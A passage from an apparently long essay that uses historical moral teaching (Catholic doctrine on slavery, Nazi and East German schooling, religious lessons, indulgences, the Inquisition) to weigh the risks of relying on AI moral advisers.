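Looking only at withdrawn teachings makes past moral instruction seem worse than it was, because institutions seldom announce that an uncontroversial teaching still stands. Lutheran and Catholic catechisms taught millions of children not to kill, steal or bear false witness, and hardly anyone now thinks those lessons were mistaken. The campaigners who told Chinese parents that foot-binding harmed their daughters were also right. No historian has drawn a random sample of past moral instruction, so nobody can say what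 share of it was right.

A withdrawal may not last either. In 2013 President Putin told the Russian government to develop a unified account of Russian history for schools, free of contradictions and multiple interpretations. Suslov, writing on a blog of the Kennan Institute, a research centre on Russia, compares the project to the Short Course, the Stalin-era history of the Communist Party. The latest official position can't settle what was right, because whether the Soviet authorities were correct in 1988 doesn't depend on whether a later government changed its mind.

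### Objections from the people harmed

People wronged by a moral teaching have often said so at the time, and their objections are evidence that does not depend on hindsight. In the 1680s Lourenço da Silva de Mendouça, who represented brotherhoods of black Catholics, went to Rome to petition against the enslavement of Africans. In 1686 the Holy Office, the Vatican's department for doctrine, condemned enslaving innocent people by force or fraud and buying people enslaved in this way, but the ruling had little effect on the trade. In his 1789 autobiography, Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, asked Christians how they could reconcile slavery with the command to treat others as they would wish to be treated.

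The Church went on permitting some slavery. *Was Catholic moral doctrine on slavery erroneous?* (2005), a post on a personal blog, quotes an instruction the Holy Office issued on 20 June 1866, six months after the United States abolished slavery. The Holy Office stated that selling, buying or giving away a slave was not against natural or divine law. The buyer had to find out whether the slave had justly lost his liberty, and the seller must not endanger the slave's life, virtue or Catholic faith. A century later, the Second Vatican Council listed slavery among the "infamies" that insult human dignity, and Pope John Paul II later taught that it is intrinsically evil, meaning wrong in all circumstances.

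Defenders of the Church again describe the change as development. According to Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Development of Moral Teaching*, Dulles distinguishes absolute bondage from milder forms of servitude, which he thinks societies can eliminate only gradually. He expects that some kind of subjection will always be part of human life. Other critics of Noonan complain that he treats the opinions of individual saints and theologians as the teaching of the whole Church.

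Dulles's distinction is reasonable, since a medieval serf and a plantation slave led very different lives. But the 1866 instruction was about buying and selling people, which is hard to call a mild form of servitude. And if slavery is wrong in all circumstances, it was wrong in 1866. The complaint about authority matters to Catholics who want to know whether the Church can err in its most solemn teaching. It matters less for measuring accuracy, because a slaveholder who asked his confessor for guidance heard what the confessor had learned, whatever its official rank.

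The objection to this test is that people also complain about measures that are right. Slaveholders said abolition would ruin them and sincerely believed they were the injured party. A protest is therefore better evidence when it appeals to a principle the instructor already accepts. Equiano asked Christians to apply their own Golden Rule to Africans. The slaveholders had no comparable argument, because they were asking to keep a power that none of them would have wanted anyone to hold over him.

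The test also misses those who cannot protest. Forethought points out that much past progress came from groups who argued, marched and went on strike for themselves. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Digital minds couldn't either if their designers made them content to serve and unable to complain.

On slavery, correction came mainly from people with little or no authority over official teaching. The Quakers of Philadelphia disowned Benjamin Lay in 1738 after he denounced Quaker slaveholders. Twenty years later they began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they banned members from owning them. Quakers and evangelical Anglicans helped to found the British campaign against the slave trade in 1787, and Equiano toured the country with his book. Enslaved people fought for their own freedom in Haiti from 1791 and rebelled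 in Jamaica in 1831. The Jamaican leader, Samuel Sharpe, was a Baptist deacon who had drawn his own conclusions from the Bible that missionaries taught him. Less than two years after the Jamaican rebellion, Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most British colonies.

Pope Gregory XVI condemned the slave trade in 1839, after decades of Protestant campaigning and under diplomatic pressure from Britain, which also had commercial motives. Some Catholics had opposed slavery much earlier, and the Irish leader Daniel O'Connell was a prominent abolitionist, but they had not changed what the hierarchy taught.

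Being an outsider does not make a critic right. American Protestant reformers of much the same kind later gave the country its temperance textbooks. Central authorities, once persuaded, also helped spread the correction. British treaties and warships did more to stop the Atlantic slave trade than pamphlets alone could have. But if Quakers and Baptists had taken their views on slavery from the authorities they were criticizing, those authorities would have had less reason to change.

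### The arithmetic of shared error

A shared error is a mistake that many people hold because they took it from the same source. Suppose everyone follows the advice of an AI that is right on 90% of yes-or-no moral questions. The probability that it answers 20 independent questions correctly is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the chance that the whole population is wrong on at least one of them is about 88%.

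Now suppose that 1,000 people answer each question without an adviser. Each is right only 60% of the time, but their mistakes are independent. On average 600 of them will be right about any question, give or take about 15, and the chance that the majority is not right is only about one in ten billion. This is an example of the jury theorem published in 1785 by Condorcet, who also wrote the essays on public instruction. The theorem seems to favour a crowd of mediocre judges over one very good adviser.

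Real people of one era do not form their moral views independently, however. In 1850, white Southerners in the United States heard about slavery from similar preachers and newspapers, and many profited from it, so asking another thousand of them whether it was right would have added little information.

Suppose instead that on one question in ten, a common prejudice misleads people, so that each person is right only 30% of the time. On the other questions each person is right about 63% of the time, which keeps the overall average at 60%. The majority is now almost certain to be right on nine questions out of ten and almost certain to be wrong on the tenth, which makes it no more accurate than the adviser.

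| Who answers 20 questions | Average mistakes per person | Chance that the majority goes wrong at least once | People still right when the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who all follow one adviser | 2 | 88% | None |
| 1,000 independent people | 8 | About 1 in 500 million | About 500 |
| 1,000 people with a common prejudice | 8 | 88% | About 300 |

The last column shows the most important difference between following the adviser and sharing a prejudice. When the prejudiced crowd is wrong, about 300 people still have the right answer and can argue for it, as the early abolitionists did, but nobody has the right answer when the adviser is wrong.

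On the other hand, the adviser has the large benefit of reducing each person's mistakes from eight to two. Whether this outweighs the loss of dissent depends on how serious the shared mistakes are and how long they last. If the loss of dissent prolonged slavery by a century, for example, that harm would outweigh the benefit of fewer everyday misjudgements.

The 88% figure also assumes that errors on different questions are independent. If all 20 answers followed from one premise with a 10% chance of being false, the chance of any error would be only 10%, but a false premise would make all 20 answers wrong. Consulting several advisers would help if their mistakes were independent. If three advisers were each right 90% of the time, the chance of all three being wrong about a given question would be one in a thousand, and the chance of this happening at least once in 20 questions would be about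 2%. But companies train their models on much of the same text, and there is some evidence that AI advice makes people's views more alike.

### An adviser from 1850

If engineers in 1850 had built an AI adviser and trained it on the opinions of the leading philosophers, clergy, judges and scientists of Europe and America, most of its advice about keeping promises, paying debts and caring for the sick would still seem good.

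Its advice on other subjects would not. In September 1850 the United States passed the Fugitive Slave Act, which punished people who sheltered runaways. A Boston family hiding a woman who had escaped slavery in Georgia might have asked the adviser what to do, and many eminent lawyers and ministers would have told them to obey the law. Most educated people opposed votes for women. On empire, even John Stuart Mill, who opposed slavery and supported women's suffrage, wrote in *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it improved them.

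A better design might have avoided some of these errors. An adviser that weighed arguments instead of counting authorities could have read Equiano, or the autobiography that Frederick Douglass published in 1845 after escaping from slavery, and noticed that slavery's defenders had no good answer to them. Two of the tests of accuracy, checking facts and listening to the people harmed, could have been applied in 1850 without waiting for an institution to change its position.

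Other errors would have been harder for the adviser to avoid. English law still allowed the death penalty for sex between men. Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had written a careful argument against punishing it at all, but he never dared to publish it, and it did not appear in full until 1978. The adviser would therefore have had to work out the argument itself. If it had done so, its makers would probably have concluded that it was faulty and retrained it.

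Present-day engineers may be in a similar position without knowing it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) raises the worry that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of twenty-first-century humans. The essay, by a pseudonymous philosophy writer, recommends that AI systems follow the true moral theory if there is one, and otherwise a reasonable compromise among theories. An imagined parliament would reach the compromise, with each theory given votes in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. Sam Altman's proposal for ChatGPT, a weighted average of humanity's moral views, instead starts from what people believe now.

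The 1850 case raises problems for all of these standards. An average of the moral views of 1850 would have included the period's prejudices. An adviser aiming at the truth might have done much better, but its users would have had no reliable way to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction. A compromise would have depended on whose views counted as reasonable, and the men who decided that in 1850 would have excluded most of humanity. Predicting what people would believe after ideal reflection avoids that exclusion in principle, but somebody has to make the prediction, and nobody can check it. Philosophers have not agreed on which standard an adviser should aim at.

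## How long taught moral beliefs last

The harm done by a false moral lesson depends partly on how long people believe it. After the authority that introduced a belief stops teaching it, the people who learned it may keep it for life, they may pass it on to their children, or another institution, such as a church, may go on teaching it. The Chinese textbook study surveyed students too soon after they left school to test any of these possibilities.

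Much of the best evidence comes from Germany, where official teaching changed abruptly in 1933, in 1945 and, in the East, in 1990. Researchers have since surveyed people who grew up under each regime.

### Separating cohort, age and period

Suppose a survey in 1996 finds that 61-year-olds are more prejudiced than 31-year-olds. The older group may have learned prejudice at school (a cohort effect), or people may become more prejudiced as they age (an age effect). Questioning the same cohort again ten years later helps separate the two, but by then something may have changed everyone's views (a period effect).

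Surveys alone cannot fully separate the three, because a person's birth year plus their age gives the year of the survey. Suppose that

prejudice = a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

A linear model of survey answers can give age, survey year and birth year the slopes a, p and c. Adding 1 to p and subtracting 1 from both a and c leaves every prediction unchanged, because survey year − age − birth year is always zero. A steady trend across birth years could therefore reflect many different combinations of the three effects.

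Researchers can get around this problem by looking for a cohort that differs from people both older and younger, which a steady trend cannot produce. They can also compare people of the same age who grew up under different governments, or people born in the same year whose regions changed their schools at different times.

### Germans who grew up under the Nazis

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for a cohort whose anti-Semitic beliefs stood out. Between 1933 and 1945, German schools taught racial doctrine throughout the curriculum, not only in biology. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook were about race.

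The German General Social Survey included seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Voigtländer and Voth used the answers of 5,300 people with German parents and grandparents, living in 264 towns and cities. They counted someone as a committed antisemite only if the person gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions. The three questions were whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims for money.

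About 10% of people born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among those born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Among everyone born outside the 1930s, 3.6% were committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth estimated that the share was 5.8 percentage points higher in the 1930s cohort, after adjusting for education and other characteristics. The cohort's average answer to all seven questions was also 0.35 points more hostile, or about 0.3 standard deviations (SD). China's new textbooks raised trust in officials by a similar amount, 0.25 SD, but the Germans answered at least fifty years after the teaching had ended. Voth told the Associated Press it was striking that the effect "doesn't go away afterward," according to The Forward's *Germans who grew up in Nazi era more anti-Semitic*.

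The 5.8-point figure probably overstates the effect of Nazi teaching, because the comparison group includes many much younger people and antisemitism declined fairly steadily among Germans born later. When Voigtländer and Voth compared the 1930s cohort only with others born before 1950, the gap was 3.9 points. Even in the 1930s cohort, only about one person in ten was a committed antisemite. Nobody had asked these people the same questions in 1945, so the study can't show how much their prejudice had faded.

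The teaching had more effect where it fitted what people already believed, but earlier prejudice was not necessary for it to work. Several parties with a mainly anti-Jewish programme stood in German national elections between 1890 and 1912. Being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed antisemite by about 4 percentage points in places where these parties had won no votes, and by about 8 points where they had averaged 10% of the vote.

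Local differences in radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not predict how antisemitic the cohort became. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organizations were probably the main influence. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination. Schools taught Nazi doctrine everywhere in Germany, so the researchers could not compare pupils who received it with pupils who did not.

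### Other explanations for the gap

Old age probably does not explain the gap, because people born before 1920 were even older when surveyed and were less antisemitic. Wartime suffering is a more plausible explanation, especially as Nazi propaganda blamed the bombing of German cities on a Jewish conspiracy. Voigtländer and Voth tested this in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), an earlier working paper based on the same surveys. They found that people in heavily bombed cities were no more antisemitic than people elsewhere, even among those born in the 1920s and 1930s. The test cannot rule out the effects of hardships that children suffered all over Germany, such as hunger or the loss of a father.

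Parents may also have contributed. A child born in 1939 had barely started school when the regime fell. Voigtländer and Voth reply that children favour their own group from an early age, and quote Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, who remembered swallowing nationalist instruction at five or six "as naturally as our morning milk". But in their working paper, which groups birth years differently, about 7% of people born between 1935 and 1944 were committed antisemites, much the same share as among those born in the previous twenty years. Most of the younger group had spent little or no time in a Nazi school, so some must have learned their prejudice from adults at home or elsewhere.

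Men born in the 1920s are a puzzle for the theory because many of them went through both Nazi schools and the Hitler Youth, yet they were no more likely than other Germans to be committed antisemites. Women born in the same decade were more likely to be, and both sexes gave more hostile answers on average. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical young men had died in the war. Many had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat branch of the SS, which suffered very heavy casualties. As evidence, they found that fewer men of this age had survived to take part in the survey in places with more antisemitic activity before and during the Nazi period. Some survivors may also have changed their minds after fighting for a regime that led them to defeat.

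Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) re-examine a companion study by Voigtländer and Voth, which linked antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s to medieval pogroms in the same towns. The finding about votes before 1914 also assumes that towns keep their attitudes for generations, so any flaw in the companion study would matter more for that finding than for the gap between cohorts.

### Re-education after 1945

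The Allies who occupied Germany tried to reverse what the Nazis had taught. They took control of newspapers, revised school curricula and made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about them. Each of the four occupying powers ran its own zone, and Voigtländer and Voth compared the zones to study which methods worked.

The American denazification programme affected about a quarter of the population of the American zone through investigations and punishments. The Americans dealt with many minor offenders quickly and severely but left the most important cases until last, and some leading Nazis escaped. By 1948, more than 80% of the civil servants they had dismissed were back at work. German support for the programme in the zone fell from 57% in 1946 to 17% in 1949. In the Bavarian district of Wolfratshausen, where a fifth of the inhabitants had been Nazi party members, the district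 head and a colleague stamped every questionnaire "nothing prejudicial known".

The British concentrated on powerful Nazis, and in 1946 Germans generally wanted them to be stricter. Soviet officials were thorough in removing senior figures, especially judges, but invited ordinary Nazi Party members without serious crimes on their record to join the Communists.

In the surveys of 1996 and 2006, 7.6% of respondents in the former French zone and 6.7% in the American zone were committed antisemites, compared with 3.9% in the British zone and 3.0% in the Soviet zone. Adjusting for earlier votes for antisemitic parties and the Nazis barely changed this ranking. Within 100 kilometres of the border between the British and American zones, people on the British side were also less antisemitic. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that punishing the main culprits persuaded people that antisemitism was wrong,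 while punishing very large numbers caused resentment.

This is a reasonable interpretation, but four zones are too few to establish it. The American zone included Bavaria and the British zone covered north-western Germany, and these regions differed in religion and in many other ways. People in the Soviet zone went on to live under communism for forty years. The British and Soviet programmes had little in common except that both targeted senior Nazis. Many of the respondents were also born after every programme had ended.

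The overall effect of re-education is also hard to judge. American surveys in 1946 classified almost 40% of Germans as antisemites, and close to half of those as hard-core. German surveys in the early 1950s put the share of antisemites at about a third, and later studies found similar proportions into the 1970s. A 1989 West German survey classified only 46% of people as not antisemitic and found that 14% had strongly or extremely negative views of Jews. The surveys used different questions, so they cannot measure the change precisely, but they suggest that antisemitism remained common for decades. Some people may also have hidden their views, since antisemitism had gone from official policy to a public taboo.

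### East Germans after reunification

East Germany's Communist government lasted until 1990, far longer than the Nazi regime. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) asked whether living under Communism had changed what people expected from the state. They used a large household survey in which respondents said in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care.

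In 1997 East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say that the state should be wholly or mainly responsible. Older people tended to favour state responsibility less than younger people in the West, but more in the East. The gap between East and West was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Ageing alone would not have opposite effects in the two halves of one country, so the likelier cause is that older East Germans had spent more years under communism.

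These answers are about the role of government, but whether a society owes support to its weakest members is also a moral question. It is less clear that East Germans learned them from official teaching. They were used to a state that looked after them, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about a quarter of the gap to the money the eastern regions received from the rest of the country. Even East Germans who later said they had joined the protests or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 favoured the state more than West Germans did in four of the five areas. Many people may have rejected the regime but kept the expectations they had formed under it.

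Between 1997 and 2002 the gap shrank by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that rate it would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. They followed the same people over time and found that about two-thirds of the change came from individuals changing their minds. The rest came from older people dying and younger people joining the survey.

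When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, this forecast looked too optimistic. The gap had narrowed significantly since 2002 only on support for the unemployed. The gap on support for the sick was still 9.8 points and, at its recent pace, would take about another century to close. The 2,327 people who had answered in all three years showed no significant convergence after 2002. Most East Germans who were going to change their minds had apparently done so within about twelve years of reunification.

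### How a gap can fade when nobody changes their mind

A belief can become rarer in a society even if everyone who learned it keeps it for life. This process is called generational replacement. If s is the share of the population that received the teaching and g is the gap between those people and everyone else, the teaching raises the average for the whole population by

s × g

In the German figures, people born in the 1930s made up about 17% of the respondents and were 5.8 percentage points more likely than others to be committed antisemites, so they raised the national share by about 1 point (0.17 × 5.8). The table shows how this effect would fade if nobody changed their mind and the cohort's share of the population fell as in the second column, which uses invented figures.

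The last column also includes inheritance by the cohort's children, who are assumed to make up a steady 20% of the population and to inherit a quarter of the gap. This adds 0.20 × 0.25 × 5.8, or about 0.3 points.

| Years after the survey | Cohort's share of the population | Points added without inheritance | Points added with inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
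| 20 | 6% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If the prejudice is not passed on, nine-tenths of the effect of the teaching disappears in thirty years as members of the cohort die, even though no survivor has become less prejudiced. A government that ran an anti-racism campaign during those years might wrongly credit the campaign with the decline. If the prejudice is passed on, about a quarter of the effect remains, nearly all of it among people who never received the original teaching.

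Some evidence suggests that children inherit such beliefs. The 2017 survey included Germans born in the 1990s, after reunification. Those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and old people, though the differences on the other three questions could have been chance. Being born in the East itself made no measurable difference, so parents seem to have mattered more than surroundings.

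Friends and neighbours may also help taught beliefs last. Voigtländer and Voth found that a town's votes for antisemitic parties before 1933 predicted present attitudes best among people who said that their family or friends agreed with one another about foreigners. The link was weaker in cities that had taken in many Germans expelled from eastern Europe after the war. They also found that in towns where the 1930s cohort was especially antisemitic, even people born after 1975 were more antisemitic. This pattern remained after adjusting for votes before 1914, though the towns may have differed in other ways that affected both generations.

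### The end of compulsory religious lessons

Nazi and Communist schooling both ended when a regime collapsed, so it is hard to separate the effects of the lessons from those of everything else that changed. Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024), in *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, studied a much smaller change. In most West German states after the war, pupils took Catholic or Protestant lessons by default. A pupil who completed the academic track might receive 1,000 hours of them, more than four times as many as in physics. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven states began letting pupils choose a non-religious ethics course instead.

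Because the states acted at different times, Arold and colleagues could use difference in differences, as the Chinese textbook study did. They compared adults who started school before and after their state's reform with people the same ages from states that did not change their rules at that time. Their data cover up to 58,000 adults who started school between 1950 and 2004.

| Outcome in adulthood | Effect of ending compulsory religious lessons |
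|---|---|
| How religious people say they are | −0.07 SD |
| Prayer | −0.05 SD |
| Going to church | −0.07 SD |
| Church membership | −0.08 SD |
| Trust, reciprocity and volunteering | No significant effect |
| Political interest and voting | No significant effect |

The reform made people 2.9 percentage points less likely to call themselves religious, compared with an average of 52%. That is a small effect, but most pupils kept taking religious lessons after the reform, and even recently only about one in five took ethics or a similar subject. The estimate also includes the effects of changes to religious lessons, which came to involve less prayer and less literal reading of the Bible, and of the choice itself, which may have signalled that it was acceptable not to be religious.

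The evidence is fairly strong. Religiosity was not already falling faster in the reforming states, and the effect was larger when Arold and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. But with only eleven states, chance is hard to exclude. When they randomly shuffled the reform dates among the states, up to one shuffle in ten produced an estimate at least as negative as the one they found.

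The results on trust and volunteering suggest that schools can weaken religious belief without making people less considerate. But pupils who dropped religious education had to take ethics instead, so the results do not rule out a lasting effect from moral lessons. To test for one, researchers would need to compare pupils who had moral lessons with pupils who had none.

Churches and parents also went on teaching religion outside school. The effect appeared mostly in predominantly Catholic counties, where religion had tended to be more deeply rooted. Compulsory lessons may have had the most effect where the rest of the community supported them, although the regional samples were small.

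### What makes a taught belief last

Moral beliefs can last even when they are false. Some people who learned the Nazis' false claims about Jews as children still believed them in old age, although German governments had publicly rejected those claims after 1945. None of these studies can show whether true beliefs last longer than false ones, because none compares a true lesson with a false one taught equally intensively. True beliefs may have an advantage when people can check them. American children could compare their temperance lessons with the drinkers they knew, but after the Holocaust few Germans had Jewish neighbours whose ordinary lives might have contradicted what they had learned.

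Age at exposure seems to matter, but long experience in adulthood can apparently also have a lasting effect on people's views. The Nazi evidence suggests that early teaching matters. However, East Germans born in 1930 or earlier, who were at least in their mid-teens when Communist rule began, differed more from West Germans of the same age than the youngest East Germans differed from their West German peers.

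There is better evidence that a belief lasts when it fits what people around the learner already think. Nazi teaching had its largest effect in places that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth estimated that its effect on average attitudes was only about a fifth as large where Social Democrats and Communists had been strongest in the 1920s as where those parties had no support. Families and churches can preserve a belief after the state stops teaching it or begins to teach the opposite.

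History therefore supports premise H2, that changes in belief lasted after the teaching stopped, at least for some people and some beliefs. But this evidence comes from schools and governments that had years to influence people, whereas some experiments on conversations with AI check for lasting effects after only two weeks. The clearest example of a lasting taught belief is also a false and murderous doctrine, so the fact that such beliefs can last is as much a reason to fear mistaken teaching as to welcome sound teaching.

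## Abuses and the safeguards tried against them

Premise F2 of the fearful argument from precedent is that past instructors abused their position. They did so in at least four ways. Some taught doctrines that brought them money, some exploited what people confided, some punished anyone who disagreed, and some took over schools that others had built for a different purpose. Historians know the cases below well partly because they were scandals, so the cases are good evidence of how abuse happens but not of how common it was.

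### Selling indulgences

In Catholic doctrine, people whose sins a priest has forgiven may still face punishment for them, on earth or in purgatory, where souls are purified after death. An indulgence cancels some or all of that punishment. By the late Middle Ages people often obtained one by giving money to a cause the pope had approved, and from 1476 they could also obtain one for a dead relative.

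In 1514 Albert of Brandenburg needed the pope's permission to become Archbishop of Mainz while keeping the church offices he already held. The permission cost about 30,000 gold florins, which he borrowed from the Fugger bank. To repay the loan, he took charge of selling an indulgence that Pope Leo X had proclaimed for the rebuilding of St Peter's in Rome. Half the proceeds went to Rome and half towards Albert's debt, though buyers heard only about St Peter's. The bank's agents accompanied the preachers to collect its share.

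Albert's instructions to the preachers set a scale of payments, from 25 florins for a king or archbishop down to half a florin for people of modest means. The poor could pray and fast instead. People who paid on behalf of the dead did not have to confess or even be sorry for their own sins.

Luther complained in *Letter to the Archbishop of Mainz, 1517* that people who bought indulgence letters believed the letters guaranteed their salvation and that souls left purgatory as soon as the money was in the chest. The archbishop had authorized the sale and was profiting from it.

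Other indulgences paid for things that people needed. *Documents on the papal plenary indulgences 1300-1517 preached in the Regnum Teutonicum*, edited by the historian Stuart Jenks, includes one for repairing dikes in the Netherlands. Buyers could see whether the dikes had been repaired, but they had no way to find out whether an indulgence had shortened anyone's time in purgatory, so they had to trust the people taking their money.

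### Was confession itself a way to make money?

The economists Ekelund, Hébert and Tollison explain purgatory, compulsory confession and indulgences together as ways for a monopoly church to extract money. In their view, the Church charged richer sinners more for the same reason any monopolist charges more to customers who can afford it.

Arruñada replies that the timing is wrong. The Church reorganized confession in the thirteenth century, when it faced strong competition from heretical movements, and that competition would have made it hard to overcharge the rich. Making confession an annual duty also added little opportunity for profit, because people already confessed on their deathbeds, when it was easiest to get money from them.

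He adds that a fair judge would also charge the rich more. Suppose a merchant earns 200 florins a year and a labourer earns 20. A fine of 1 florin costs the labourer about eighteen days' income but the merchant less than two, so a judge who wanted to deter both equally would fine the merchant 10 florins. A monopolist might also charge the merchant 10, because the merchant can pay it, so one cannot tell from the prices alone whether the Church wanted to prevent sin or make money.

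This is a good reply for penances, but it does not excuse the indulgence of 1517. A fine deters wrongdoing only if the wrongdoer pays it, and a son's payment for his dead father cannot deter the father. Arruñada accepts that some popes sold indulgences as if they conferred salvation. He also found that the Indiana Catholics who confessed more often gave somewhat more money to the Church, even after he controlled for how much they helped the poor. He treats this as tentative evidence that confession has a cost as well as a benefit, though he points out that most church income pays for services and charity. It seems most likely that confession was more than a way to raise money, but that some clergy used it for that purpose.

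### Sexual abuse in the confessional

A confessor knew his penitents' weaknesses and could refuse to absolve them. In 1535 a church court in Toledo tried Alonso de Valdelamar, the parish priest of Almodóvar. The court heard evidence that he had refused to absolve a girl unless she had sex with him, had seduced a married penitent, and had repeatedly assaulted another woman in the church. It found the charges proved, confined him to his church for thirty days, fined him ten ducats and let him return to his parish.

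The Church called this offence solicitation. In 1561 the pope gave the Spanish Inquisition power to try it throughout Spain, on the theory that nobody with correct beliefs would abuse a sacrament. This made solicitation an offence against faith rather than against the woman, and inquisitors could punish a priest's conduct only if they could connect it with confession. When they tried Pedro de Villalobos in 1581, they had evidence that he had also seduced two sisters and their aunt, but that was outside their jurisdiction.

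The Inquisition's registers list 3,775 cases of solicitation between 1723 and 1820, or about 39 a year, in a country where millions of people confessed every year. This figure greatly understates the abuse, since most women kept silent to protect their reputations. Many of those who came forward did so five or ten years later, because another confessor had refused to absolve them until they reported it.

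An Inquisition tribunal usually needed two accusers before it would act. In 1597 an inquisitor touring part of the Barcelona district received ten accusations of solicitation against priests. He suspended seven because each had only one witness and another because the priest had already been punished, which left two for trial.

Juan Antonio Llorente, a former secretary of the Inquisition, explained the gap between accusations and convictions differently. He thought innocent nuns had misunderstood their confessors' questions. This may have happened sometimes, but it does not explain why the Church had to threaten women to get them to report. Most cases that reached trial also ended in conviction.

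Convicted priests generally lost the right to hear confessions, or at least women's confessions, and many were confined to a monastery for a time. The inquisitors read the priests' sentences in private to avoid scandal. They were much more energetic in prosecuting lay people for what they said. The Toledo tribunal's record for 1575 to 1610 contains 52 cases of solicitation and 264 of people who had said that sex between unmarried people was not a mortal sin. Many people who said this were publicly whipped.

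### The Inquisition and the fear of neighbours

The Inquisition operated from around 1480 until 1834, mainly to punish heresy. Trials started with secret accusations, typically from relatives, neighbours or colleagues, and often ended with a sentence at a public ceremony. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth collected records of 67,521 trials and estimated a total of about 136,000 (*The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, 2021). More than a quarter of the trials concerned things people had said or written.

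The Inquisition held about 380 trials a year on average, so few Spaniards ever faced one, but the inquisitors relied on fear. According to one of their manuals, the main purpose of a trial and execution was to frighten others. Drelichman and colleagues therefore measured how regularly persecution happened in a place, using the share of years with surviving records in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident. They then compared present-day municipalities.

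| Outcome today | How it differs where persecution was greater |
|---|---|
| Income per person | Median below €18,000 where trials took place in more than three years out of four, compared with €19,450 where none are on record |
| Secondary or higher education | 2.7 percentage points lower where trials took place in half of all years than where there were none |
| Trust in other people | 0.03 to 0.05 SD lower for each SD of persecution |
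| Church attendance | 1.3 to 3.7% higher for each SD of persecution |

The higher church attendance suggests the Inquisition may have had some lasting success in its official aim. One would expect lower trust in towns where any acquaintance might be an informer, though the difference in trust is very small.

The Inquisition paid its own expenses from fines and confiscated property, so it had reason to look for heretics in rich towns. Drelichman and colleagues found that in Castile, persecution was five times higher in places that had a hospital, a sign of local wealth in the early sixteenth century. This is evidence against the main alternative explanation, that the inquisitors chose places that were already poor or unusually religious. When the researchers allowed for this earlier wealth, the link with lower income shrank by a third but remained, and the link with church attendance fell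 by about half.

The researchers accept that they cannot strictly prove persecution caused these differences. Many prosperous Castilian towns declined in the seventeenth century because of plague, taxation and lost trade, and having a hospital is only a rough guide to how prosperous a town was to begin with. More than half of municipalities have no recorded trials, and in some regions that may only mean the records are lost. The researchers also had to estimate income from satellite images of lights at night. The study is reasonable evidence that persecution had a lasting effect, but its estimate that Spain would be 4.1% richer without the Inquisition is far too precise.

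The case of Luis de León shows a harm that statistics cannot measure. León, a poet and theologian at Salamanca, had questioned the accuracy of the Vulgate, the Church's official Latin Bible. Rival professors denounced him, and he spent nearly five years in prison from 1572 before the Inquisition released him. One of his two main accusers was Bartolomé de Medina, whose doctrine of probabilism gave penitents some protection against strict confessors. In 1592 the Church issued a new edition of the Vulgate with thousands of corrections. Other scholars could see that León had been imprisoned after questioning a text that the Church itself later corrected.

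Spain may not be unusual in this. *‘Forgetting’ or ‘Precipitation’*, a study of Chinese companies' attitudes to risk, cites research that links the Qing dynasty's persecution of writers to lower trust in China today.

### Public denunciation in China

During the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, crowds forced teachers, officials and writers to stand on platforms and confess to political crimes while colleagues, pupils and sometimes relatives publicly denounced them. On 5 August 1966, pupils at an elite girls' school in Beijing beat to death their deputy head, Bian Zhongyun, who had belonged to the Communist Party for 25 years. Later that month, the national leadership forbade the police to suppress the student movement. According to later official figures, 1,772 people died in the violence in Beijing that August and September.

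Mao's Party decided which groups counted as enemies, but local crowds generally chose the victims. Many people joined in because refusing to denounce a colleague could make them the next target. A public meeting is therefore weak evidence of how many people believed the accusations. In 1981 the Party condemned the Cultural Revolution as a disaster and held Mao chiefly responsible.

### A school system changes hands

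Germany's constitution of 1919 required schools to teach in the spirit of the German nation and of reconciliation between peoples, and teachers to take care not to offend those who thought differently. It was still formally in force when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

In April 1933 a law let the Nazi government dismiss Jewish and politically unreliable teachers. In September Prussia, the largest German state, ordered its schools to teach racial doctrine. In 1934 a new national ministry began to take over powers that had belonged to the separate states, and by 1937 nearly all teachers had joined the Nazi teachers' league. The regime used existing schools, where attendance was already compulsory, and most of the teachers stayed in their jobs. More than fifty years later, some of their pupils still believed what they had learned.

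Before 1933, several states divided control of Germany's schools, but this was not enough to protect the schools from a government willing to abolish the division. Capture can also have good results, as when the Allies used the same school system to teach against Nazism in 1945. Compulsory schools make it easier for whoever controls them to spread a doctrine.

### Harm in voluntary movements

Abuse can occur without legal force, even in movements that people join freely. Arruñada describes Catholic movements, including Opus Dei and the Legion of Christ, in which members regularly disclose their private thoughts to superiors and report one another's faults. A similar practice in monastic orders led to so much abusive control that a papal decree restricted it in 1890. Arruñada relies partly on critical accounts by former members, who may not be typical, but later events confirmed the worst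 fears about one of these movements.

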